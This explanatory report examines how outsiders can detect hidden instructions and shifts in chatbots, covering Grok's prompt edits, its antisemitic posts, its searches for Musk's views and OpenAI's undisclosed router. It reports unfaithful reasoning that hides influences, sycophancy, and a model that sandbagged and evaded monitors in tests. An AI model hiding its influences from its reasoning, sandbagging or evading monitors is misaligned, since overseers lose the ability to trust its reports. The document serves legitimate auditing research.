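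Grok's public replies also don't fit the recited wording very well. Grok called the claim "highly contested" and said it was "skeptical of both sides", which someone who accepted the claim as real would not say. On the same day, a user asked Grok whether its March answer to Musk still held, and it again said that no credible evidence supported the claim. The edited text may have conflicted with other parts of the prompt. A prompt that xAI published on Thursday told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, which fits the equivocal tone of its replies. Or Grok may have misreported the edited text.

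### What xAI admitted

xAI posted its explanation late on Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) appeared at 9:50 PM Pacific time, less than 43 hours after the edit. xAI confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". It said that this violated its policies and that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It did not publish the changed text or say who had written it.

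Outsiders had already answered the first of the four questions, whether the behavior occurred. They also had a good case that an instruction caused it, which was the second question. Newsday (2025) reported that Golbeck argued someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. News coverage alone might have made Grok mention South Africa more often in political threads, but it was unlikely to have made Grok do so under a picture of a puppy.

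Before xAI confirmed it, experts had correctly inferred that the instruction was in Grok's prompt. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* that someone was probably adding text to the prompt. He reasoned that changing the model's weights would have taken much longer and affected only answers to relevant questions.

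His conclusion was right, but neither of his reasons proves it. Golden Gate Claude brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations after Anthropic amplified part of its network, and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech mentioned this kind of change as another possible explanation. He also said that a botched round of fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of examples, could make a model overuse a newly learned pattern. An abrupt start shows only when a company switched on a change, which it might have spent weeks preparing.

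It is unclear who ordered the change or why. xAI is the only public source on whether the person behind it had the authority to make it, and the company gave no motive. Reporters generally wrote that an employee was responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed out that xAI had not quite said so, and suggested that it may have been Musk. The edit came a day after Grok contradicted Musk's post about the crosses, at 3:15 AM in California, which was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to travel with Trump.

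Gizmodo admitted that it had no proof and that workers might have wanted to tilt Grok in their boss's favor. A loyal employee would have had the same reason as Musk to act after the post, so the timing barely helps determine which of them was responsible. The hour helps even less, since it only removes the objection that Musk would have been asleep.

xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to watch Grok's answers. Within days, an outsider called ExistentialEnso used GitHub to propose adding a line that told Grok to regard claims of white genocide as true. According to NZCity, an xAI engineer accepted it, and the company reversed the change before it could take effect on X. The new review process had failed at almost the exact task for which xAI had introduced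 it. On the other hand, everyone could watch it fail.

A second problem appeared on May 15, after the off-topic replies had stopped. Grok questioned the figure of six million Jewish deaths in the Holocaust, saying that numbers could be manipulated for political reasons. xAI attributed this to the earlier unauthorized change. If so, either part of that change was still in place that day, or xAI had not yet restored the prompt everywhere. The instruction in Grok's published prompt to be extremely skeptical of mainstream authority is at least as plausible a cause.

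### The July 2025 antisemitic posts

Because of the May promises, outsiders could follow changes to Grok's published prompt when Grok next went wrong. On July 4, Musk announced that his team had significantly improved Grok. eWeek reported several prompt updates between July 6 and July 8. One new line was an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

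On Tuesday Grok began to praise Hitler. Tufekci's *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown* describes one exchange in which users asked about an account that had celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Grok made an antisemitic remark about the surname on the account. When asked who could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped Grok's replies that evening.

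Many people blamed the "politically incorrect" line. On July 10, Czopek (2025) noted in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the antisemitic posts came after the line was added, and eWeek wrote that the offensive posts seemed to have started only after the prompt changes. This was a sensible guess, since the line was new, public and obviously related to the behavior, and xAI soon deleted it.

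xAI gave a different explanation that weekend, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, it said, an update to code upstream of the bot had brought back a set of old instructions. They were live for 16 hours, until about 3 PM on July 8. To find the harmful ones, xAI's engineers ran "multiple ablations and experiments", removing lines to see whether the offensive replies stopped.

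xAI named three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". xAI said Grok had put being engaging ahead of its values and had echoed whatever leanings it found in a thread, including hate speech.

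If xAI's account is right, outsiders correctly inferred that a recent change to Grok's written instructions had caused the behavior. They also had the theme nearly right, since the first line xAI named means much the same as the published one. But they were wrong about which text was responsible and where it was, and they missed the lines instructing Grok to copy the tone of a thread. Those lines help explain why a hateful post could get a hateful reply.

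Outsiders could not have corrected the mistake from the timing, because xAI had edited the published prompt and the upstream code within about two days of each other, and only the prompt edit was visible to them. When a company publishes only part of a chatbot's instructions, people naturally suspect that part. Outsiders could have tested the public line by running the same model on the same posts with and without it, but a negative result would only have shown that the line did not cause the behavior when the upstream text was absent. xAI put the line back within days. If Grok then behaved normally, the line was not enough to cause the posts by itself.

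xAI's account also has weak points. The company did not release the test posts it used or say how often Grok misbehaved with each line removed, so nobody outside could repeat the ablations. It also said it had "refactored the entire system", and when a company changes that much at once, the improvement afterwards doesn't show which part mattered. And Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes a reply from July 5 in which Grok claimed that Jewish people dominate leadership in Hollywood studios. The July 7 update cannot have caused a reply two days earlier. That reply was far milder than the praise of Hitler, so the update may still have caused most of the damage, but Grok already had some tendency in this direction.

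The day after xAI stopped the replies, Musk said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". This roughly fits the ablations, since instructions to match a post's tone would make a model easier to lead. But his explanation puts more of the blame on users and omits that xAI itself had instructed Grok to follow them.

### Praise for Musk in November 2025

Grok's flattery of Musk in November 2025 also seemed to appear suddenly, but nobody recovered an instruction behind it and xAI did not confirm one. *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reported that, besides preferring Musk to LeBron James, Grok judged him funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus. Musk wrote on November 20 that adversarial prompting had manipulated Grok "earlier today". Moore reported that users had begun noticing the pattern over the previous week, and that on November 21 Grok stopped answering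 questions that compared Musk with other people.

Musk's explanation fits only some of the evidence. The resurrection question was plainly a joke, and once such answers went viral, thousands of people had a reason to try to get a more ridiculous one. But joke prompts would not explain why Grok favored Musk when someone asked a neutral question, or why people had noticed the pattern days before.

xAI had also just released a new model. Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk* (2025) lists the Grok 4.1 announcement under November 18 and cites a report that the model was more sycophantic than its predecessor. Sycophancy normally means agreeing with the user, so it would explain praise for Musk from his admirers better than praise for him in answer to a stranger. A tester could have put the same neutral comparisons to Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 through the API, then replaced Musk with another rich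 chief executive. If only Grok 4.1 flattered people, and it flattered everyone, the new model would be the likely cause. If it flattered only Musk, a rule or learned association about him would be more likely.

The fact that the behavior stopped doesn't show what caused it. xAI may well have told Grok on Friday to avoid such comparisons, but a company would do that whether the cause was an instruction, a new model or a prank.

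### OpenAI's rerouting of conversations

*ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* (2025) describes a different kind of change. From late on September 25, 2025, ChatGPT users found that the model answering them was not the one they had selected, though the screen still showed their selection. People who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with many devoted users, were getting answers from versions of GPT-5.

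Users also had evidence beyond the chatbot's answers. By September 27, one of them had posted technical data from the app that showed messages going to an undocumented model named "gpt-5-chat-safety", according to lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. A model name in the app's own data is much harder to explain away than a change of tone, which might be a matter of taste and which GPT-4o's admirers were primed to notice.

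OpenAI acknowledged the system the next day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a router for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that it worked message by message and that ChatGPT would say which model was active when asked. Users had correctly identified a rule, and Turley disclosed its trigger, location and stated purpose.

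OpenAI had mentioned such routing in a blog post on September 2, but only for moments of "acute distress", and The Decoder pointed out that Turley's description was broader. OpenAI had not told users when this routing happened to them. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one user who wrote that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater".

The fourth question was easier to answer than in the Grok cases, because OpenAI presented the router as company policy. But outsiders had only OpenAI's own account of its motive, and some subscribers suspected the company wanted to move them to cheaper models. The routing data could partly test this. A safety rule should switch models when a conversation becomes emotional, while a rule to save money should also switch them during long or expensive requests that involve nothing sensitive.

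### Telling the causes apart

A model update can suddenly change a chatbot's behavior without any new instruction. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to praise even bad ideas, which Platformer traced to an unannounced update. Andrew Berry of the University of Technology Sydney told reporters that OpenAI had altered its training to give more weight to user preference. Such updates tend to change many things at once, so a tester should look for differences in style, skill and speed on questions unrelated to the suspected rule. A quick check is to run the same question through both the app and the API, since a model update should affect both, while a prompt edit in one app should not affect the API.

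A chatbot's answers can also change while its prompt stays the same. When Grok again stopped naming Musk and Trump as spreaders of misinformation in April 2025, xAI said it had not changed the prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When someone asked for more openness about the other ways xAI controls Grok, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Retraining could explain Grok's new answers, but so could a change in what the search tool returned.

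Changes caused by search results should disappear when the tester turns search off. They also tend to build up gradually as new articles and posts appear, and other chatbots that search the web should drift in the same direction. If Grok had brought up South Africa only because of the refugees' arrival, its competitors should have mentioned the subject more often too, and none of them should have mentioned it in reply to an unrelated post such as a dog photo.

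If a chatbot is copying the posts around it, it should answer the same question normally in a thread of ordinary posts. Gizmodo's puppy test happened to check this by using an innocuous post from the year before, so the off-topic reply could not have come from the tone of the thread. In July, by contrast, the thread should have mattered. By xAI's account, the old instructions made Grok reinforce hate speech already in the conversation, so identical questions should have produced worse answers beneath extremist posts than beneath ordinary ones.

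If coordinated prompting caused the odd answers, they should cluster among loaded questions or accounts that joined the joke, and be rare when someone with no history asks a neutral question in a new conversation. A random sample of all replies from before the first viral post would be even better evidence, because it would show how Grok answered before the joke spread. Such a sample could directly test Musk's explanation for the November praise, provided someone had saved the replies before xAI deleted them.

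## Reading a chatbot's visible reasoning and searches

Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions within a day of its release, so users had no earlier behavior to compare this with. They noticed the searches by reading its visible reasoning, the intermediate text and search queries that some chatbots show before the final answer. Visible reasoning can show where an answer came from, but the searches in it are much better evidence than the reasons the model gives.

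### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI unveiled Grok 4 on Wednesday, July 9, 2025. The next day Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and researcher, published the result of asking it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Grok had gone through Musk's posts on X before answering. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*, 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave referred to Musk's views.

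A search restricted to Musk's account returns only Musk's posts, so one or two queries could have produced most of those 54 citations, and they aren't 54 separate pieces of evidence. The count shows that Musk dominated what Grok read on that occasion, but other people's tests are a better guide to how often this happened.

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports that he paid for an account and got the same behavior on his first attempt, with a nearly identical question. Grok first wrote in its reasoning that it had no personal opinions and that a search might help with a controversial topic. It searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and then X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", which returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence" and that it was checking whether his views "guide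 the answer", then answered "Israel".

Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* describes similar results that TechCrunch got on other subjects. When asked for its stance on abortion and on US immigration, Grok searched for Musk's views both times, and its immigration answer included a section on its alignment with them. When asked about innocuous topics, it did not consult his posts. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives the example of a question about the best type of mango, which Grok answered without referring to him.

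AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) describes two more cases. When AFP asked whether we should colonize Mars, Grok looked up Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main response. Asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok studied the polls and then checked Musk's posts, which did not mention the election. It still warned that the Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, though, Grok didn't cite Musk.

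Even when asked about Israel, Grok did not always search for Musk's views. Willison reproduces a screenshot from the X user wasted_alpha, who asked the question in the same words. Grok searched X for its own posts, found nothing relevant, searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict", and answered "Palestine".

### An instruction or a model that knows its owner

xAI may have instructed Grok, in the system prompt or through training, to consult Musk's views on controversial subjects. Willison thought it more likely that Grok searched for those views because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. In his explanation, when Grok is asked for an opinion it doesn't have, it looks for its owners' opinion. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, made a similar suggestion in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot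 searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. She thought Grok was interpreting "Who do you support?" as a question about whom xAI's leadership supports.

Willison's first reason was the system prompt, which Grok readily recited. He posted the text on GitHub under his username, simonw (2025). It opens by identifying the model as Grok 4, built by xAI, and never mentions Musk. For controversial questions that need a search, it instructs Grok to find sources that represent all parties. It also tells Grok not to mention these guidelines unless the user explicitly asks, which Willison took as a sign that xAI wasn't trying to hide the prompt.

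A commenter on GitHub soon pointed out that this recitation lacked the specification of Grok's tools. That specification might well contain a rule about whose posts to search. Willison had separately asked for the search tool's full instructions, and those did not mention Musk either. The screenshot from wasted_alpha also supports part of the recitation. Grok's reasoning there included the remark that "guidelines suggest searching for diverse sources", which matches a line in the recited prompt, although nobody had asked about instructions.

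Willison's other reason came from rewording the question. Wasted_alpha had noticed that Grok behaved very differently when "who do you support" became "who should one support". Willison tried the new wording, again asking for one word. Despite that request, Grok ran three web searches and two X searches, then wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. The subject was just as controversial, but the question no longer asked for Grok's own opinion.

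This result is evidence against a broad instruction to check Musk's views on every controversial subject, since that instruction should have applied to both wordings. It is much weaker evidence against a narrower instruction to check them whenever a user asks for Grok's opinion. Willison also reports only one run with the new wording, and Grok's searches varied even when the question stayed the same, so chance may account for some of the difference.

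The search for Grok's past statements is harder to reconcile with either version of the instruction, because a rule to follow Musk gives the model no reason to look up what Grok has said. A model searching for the views it is supposed to express might check both Musk's statements and Grok's.

AFP's Mars question fits Willison's explanation less well, because AFP did not ask for Grok's opinion. But Musk is an obvious person to consult about Mars, since he runs a rocket company and has made colonizing the planet a central goal. A tester could have asked other chatbots that search the web the same question. If they had also relied on Musk's posts, Grok's answer would be weak evidence of its owner's influence.

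None of this evidence rules out training as the cause. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, told the Associated Press that Grok's earlier odd behavior had come from prompt changes, but that this behavior "seems baked into the core". Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", and xAI was adjusting the chatbot's politics. If that training rewarded answers Musk would have liked, the model could have learned to check his opinion even if nobody wrote a rule about it. ChatGPT's goblins arose in a similar way.

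Willison concluded that there was a good chance the behavior was unintended. The evidence supports this conclusion reasonably well for the system prompt but very little for training, because outsiders knew almost nothing about how xAI had trained the model. xAI had not published a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

### xAI's explanation

xAI gave its own explanation on July 15, four days after Willison published his. In the statement, which Willison quotes, the company said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion. Knowing that it was Grok 4 by xAI, it then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

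xAI's statement almost exactly matches Willison's theory. The company could see training data and internal logs that he could not, but it published none of them. His post was already public and widely reported, so xAI could have written the same statement without investigating. It also had an obvious reason to prefer his theory that the searches were an accident over the theory that someone had told Grok to defer to the owner.

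xAI's recent record was another reason for caution. The instructions it had just blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts included text that Willison could not find in the history of its published prompts. Outsiders therefore couldn't assume that xAI's public files contained everything Grok was reading.

The new line does not show what caused the searches either. An order to ignore Musk's stated beliefs should reduce them whether they came from an instruction, a reward in training or the model's own inference, so a reduction would show only that Grok can follow a prompt.

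Two details make xAI's account more credible. On July 13, xAI promised to fix the underlying model, an awkward admission that suggests the behavior came from the weights. xAI also probably didn't tell Grok to run the search that turned up "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. If xAI's account of that search is accurate, Grok tended to look itself up when it had no ready answer to a question about itself, and that tendency could have led to its searches for Musk.

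### How often models mention what influenced them

Grok's visible reasoning mentioned the guideline about diverse sources but no rule about Musk. How strongly this suggests that there was no such rule depends on how faithful visible reasoning is, meaning how well it reports what actually affected the answer.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested how often models' visible reasoning acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the experiments. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. The six types of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and information supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

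Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long and careful-looking explanation isn't a sign of honesty. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit the hints for reward mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. This result would matter most if xAI had trained Grok to favor Musk's views by rewarding certain answers, because it suggests that Grok's reasoning might never mention the habit.

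Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. He recorded each model's answer without a hint, then gave it a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong answer. He counted the hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Five types of hint added text, and the sixth reordered the options. The five that added text produced 10,276 influential cases. Any added text can change a model's answer, so this count probably includes a few switches that the hint's suggestion didn't cause.

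Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic experiments. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Because rates can differ this much between experiments on the same model, none of them can be assumed to apply to Grok.

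The hint most like Grok's deference to Musk was that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9% of the reasoning influenced by this hint as acknowledging it, while Young's other method put the figure at 97.3%. The gap is so large because the other method accepted any phrase such as "the professor said", and used judges only when it found none. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor to reach the answer.

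So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often presented the answer as if they had reached it independently. Grok's reply to Willison is hard to classify for the same reason. In its reasoning, Grok mentioned Musk's stance and said it might guide the answer, then gave the answer without saying whether the stance had influenced it.

Final answers are even less informative. Young searched the reasoning and the answers for words associated with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the reasoning and none of the answers. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap this large means that when a chatbot's reasoning is hidden, its answers leave out most of what the reasoning would have revealed. Researchers also use this gap to study DeepSeek's models on subjects censored in China.

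*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to how such experiments define faithfulness, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an answer and find a good argument for it. That argument would be a real cause of the answer, and the reasoning would be incomplete rather than false. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn how the model solved a problem, but it is less helpful to someone looking for a hidden instruction, because the omitted part is what they are trying to find.

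Another kind of experiment suggests that the reasoning text does affect answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into a model's reasoning that told it to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein's. Some sentences gave a mild reason for the omission and others a deranged one, such as hatred of humans. The insertions changed the models' output, but the models did not report this influence. However, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work that examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early but continued to generate reasoning. The reasoning text may therefore affect only some answers.

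A rule's absence from the visible reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that the rule doesn't exist. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a real influence 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did. If a hidden rule affected the answer, the reasoning would still omit it 75% of the time. If there were no rule, the reasoning would almost never mention one, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3 in favor of no rule. At Young's average mention rate of 69.7%, the ratio would be about 3.3. Further samples of the same model's reasoning add less evidence than the first, because a model that omits a rule once is likely to omit it again.

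Newer models may be worse in this respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's monitorability, roughly how well its reasoning lets others detect what it is doing, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

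OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and said Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall. These points are reassuring for most users, but the adversarial tests are the relevant ones here because a company with a hidden rule can also tell its model to keep the rule out of its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

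### Why a logged search is better evidence

When Grok searched for Musk's posts, X's software returned actual posts that Howard and Willison could open. The query shows whose opinions Grok was looking for, whatever reason it gave. An invented search would be fairly easy to expose, because the posts would be missing or would not match the query.

The reason Grok gave, that Musk's stance might provide useful context "given his influence", has no such support. Many influential people have opinions about Israel, but in that run Grok searched by name only for Musk, its owner. The stated reason may be true but incomplete, or it could be a confabulation that makes the search sound sensible. The same caution applies to Grok's answer when AFP asked whether it had instructions to consult Musk. Grok replied that this was "not a default or mandated step", which agrees with the recited prompt but is still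 only the model's account of itself.

Users may not have seen the model's actual reasoning. When Grok 4 came out, Willison noted in *14 posts tagged "grok"* that its reasoning tokens were not visible. The short comments in the app could therefore be a summary, missing details that would have helped explain the searches.

A logged search also doesn't show whether the results changed the answer. Grok might have said "Israel" without reading any of Musk's posts. A tester could check by asking the question many times with search on and many times with it off, then comparing the answers. In the mayoral case, Musk's posts didn't discuss the election, but Grok still judged a candidate against "Elon's vision". Its idea of that vision must have come from somewhere else, perhaps other posts or its training.

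The absence of a search therefore does not rule out a hidden preference. In the prompt text it added to solve the surname problem, xAI also told Grok to avoid searching X or the web when a question concerned its own identity, behavior or preferences, and it later added "even when asked". If the model had also learned in training to agree with Musk, these instructions would have stopped the searches that revealed the preference without removing the preference itself.

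## Comparing answers while changing one thing at a time

To find out whether Musk's posts change Grok's answers, a tester has to see how Grok answers without them. The tester can run a controlled comparison by asking the same questions with search on and then off, keeping everything else the same. The tester can instead change one other factor, such as the system prompt, the wording or language of the question, or whether the question goes through the app or the API. This is a black-box test, meaning it uses only inputs and outputs, so it works even if the chatbot misreports its own instructions.

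Testers should choose the questions in advance, because anyone who picks them after seeing the answers will tend to pick those that got odd answers. They should ask each question repeatedly under each condition, since answers vary by chance. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which condition produced them. A scorer who expects a new prompt to make Grok more conservative may read conservatism into an ambiguous answer.

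Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used this design in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study run just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 people let a browser extension put political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favoring the Democrats) to +3 (favoring the Republicans) without being told which answers had used memory.

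Asking ChatGPT each question twice in each setting shows how much its answers vary by chance, which asking once would not. On questions about local election news, answers with and without memory differed by a point or more 38% of the time. But two answers in the same setting differed that much 24% of the time, so memory accounted for only part of the disagreement.

Across all the questions, memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant shift. Two users who compare screenshots may therefore see different slants even if OpenAI has written no political rule. Testing for such a rule with memory turned off avoids this problem.

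The Princeton team repeated the test about a week after the election, this time with the questions in the past tense, asking whom the user *should have* voted for. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in 34 of 616 answers to requests for voting advice, up from 2 of 576 before the vote. Chance is very unlikely to explain an increase that large. But both the timing and the wording had changed, so ChatGPT may have had a rule that lapsed after election day, or one that never covered questions about a past vote.

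Before the election, 78% of the answers giving voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, and afterwards none did. Princeton CITP says it can't tell whether the date or the wording mattered, and can't show that the loss of this source caused the recommendations. Asking each version of the question both before and after the election would have separated the effect of the date from that of the wording.

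### Grok under successive prompts

In September 2025 The New York Times published a controlled comparison of Grok's system prompts. Its reporters used xAI's API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters loaded the prompts that xAI had used at different times, which recreated the chatbot's earlier behavior.

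One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics". In June, after Grok told an X user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. xAI then added the line about politically incorrect claims and an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the change at the time. With the July 6 prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

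The updates had mixed effects overall. FlowingData, a blog about data visualization, quotes the Times's finding that by July 11 they had shifted answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

These counts are weak evidence of an overall push to the right. Suppose 21 answers moved right, 14 moved left and 6 did not move. If each of the 35 movements had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time. The difference between economic and social questions is more informative, because random movement would not normally produce it. The prompts probably changed Grok's political answers, but not in a single direction.

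Grok's answers also moved back and forth. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts of July shifted its answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On July 8 Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff". A shift that reverses when the prompt does is better evidence of the prompt's influence than a single change, since gradual drift in the news or the model would be unlikely to coincide with each of xAI's edits.

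The Times also tested Unprompted Grok, a product for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. On the same questions, its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. xAI certainly wrote the prompts deliberately, and the comparison suggests that those prompts caused the slant. But xAI is unlikely to have intended all the effects, since a third of the answers moved away from the views Musk was promoting.

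If the reporters used the same model throughout, their comparison isolates the effect of a published prompt on that model. It doesn't show which line was responsible, because several lines changed between versions. The July 11 prompt, for example, included instructions to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly. Outsiders can narrow down the cause with ablations, as xAI said its engineers did after the antisemitic posts.

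The method also leaves out any text that xAI did not publish, such as the upstream instructions it blamed for those posts. It can't detect changes to the weights either. If xAI had also retrained Grok between May and July, replaying the prompts on one model could not have revealed the effect of the retraining. An old prompt may also affect a newer model differently from the one it originally ran on.

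Musk's public statements are the best evidence of who wanted the changes, and they link one change to him more directly than any comparison of prompts could have. When Grok called misinformation and disinformation the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the answer then became "low fertility rates", a favorite concern of his.

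### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a tester asks Grok one question 200 times under an old prompt and 200 times under a new one. In this invented example, Grok gives the conservative answer 36 times under the old prompt (18%) and 62 times under the new one (31%). The usual test compares the difference between the two shares with the variation that chance would produce:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

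Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of answers, and *p* is the share in both batches combined, 98 out of 400 or 0.245. The difference is 0.13 and the denominator is about 0.043, so *z* is about 3.0. If the prompts had the same effect, the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction would be 0.0025.

That would be convincing if the tester had asked only this question, but the tester asked 41. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or about 88%, if the questions are independent and no prompt has any effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of questions, which gives 0.05/41, or about 0.0012. The result of 0.0025 is above that, so it is not significant after the correction.

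The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a tester reports. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used it for 63 comparisons between apps and APIs in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. The tester ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th value with *k* × 0.05/41. If two other questions had given smaller values, 0.0025 would pass, because the threshold for third place is about 0.0037. The same result can therefore count as a finding under one method but not another, so testers should choose the method before they see the answers.

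The tester can also use the first round to find a suspicious question, then collect new answers to that question alone. The second round involves only one test, so the ordinary threshold of 0.05 applies. This takes little extra work and guards against chance results much better than arguing over the first round's answers.

All these calculations assume that the 200 answers are independent. Suppose they came from 20 wordings asked ten times each, with different wordings under each prompt. If answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as the formula gives. The *z* of 3.0 falls to about 1.6, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Using the same wordings under both prompts avoids much of this problem, because a wording that favors conservative answers then does so in both batches.

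### The app and the API

Most large comparisons use the API because software can ask thousands of questions cheaply and the tester can choose the system prompt. Companies often reply that such tests don't represent their products. A nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions about voting in October 2026 and found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information about a third of the time. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), responded that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active because part of the research used the API. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers in a separate internal study and found them comparable.

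Wang and colleagues found substantial differences when they sent identical questions to the apps and APIs of seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They started a new chat for each question, turned off memory and most tools, and submitted each question to the app and API within seconds of each other, so that a model update could not affect only one of them. Over five runs on nine sets of test questions, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of whether models side with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the app.

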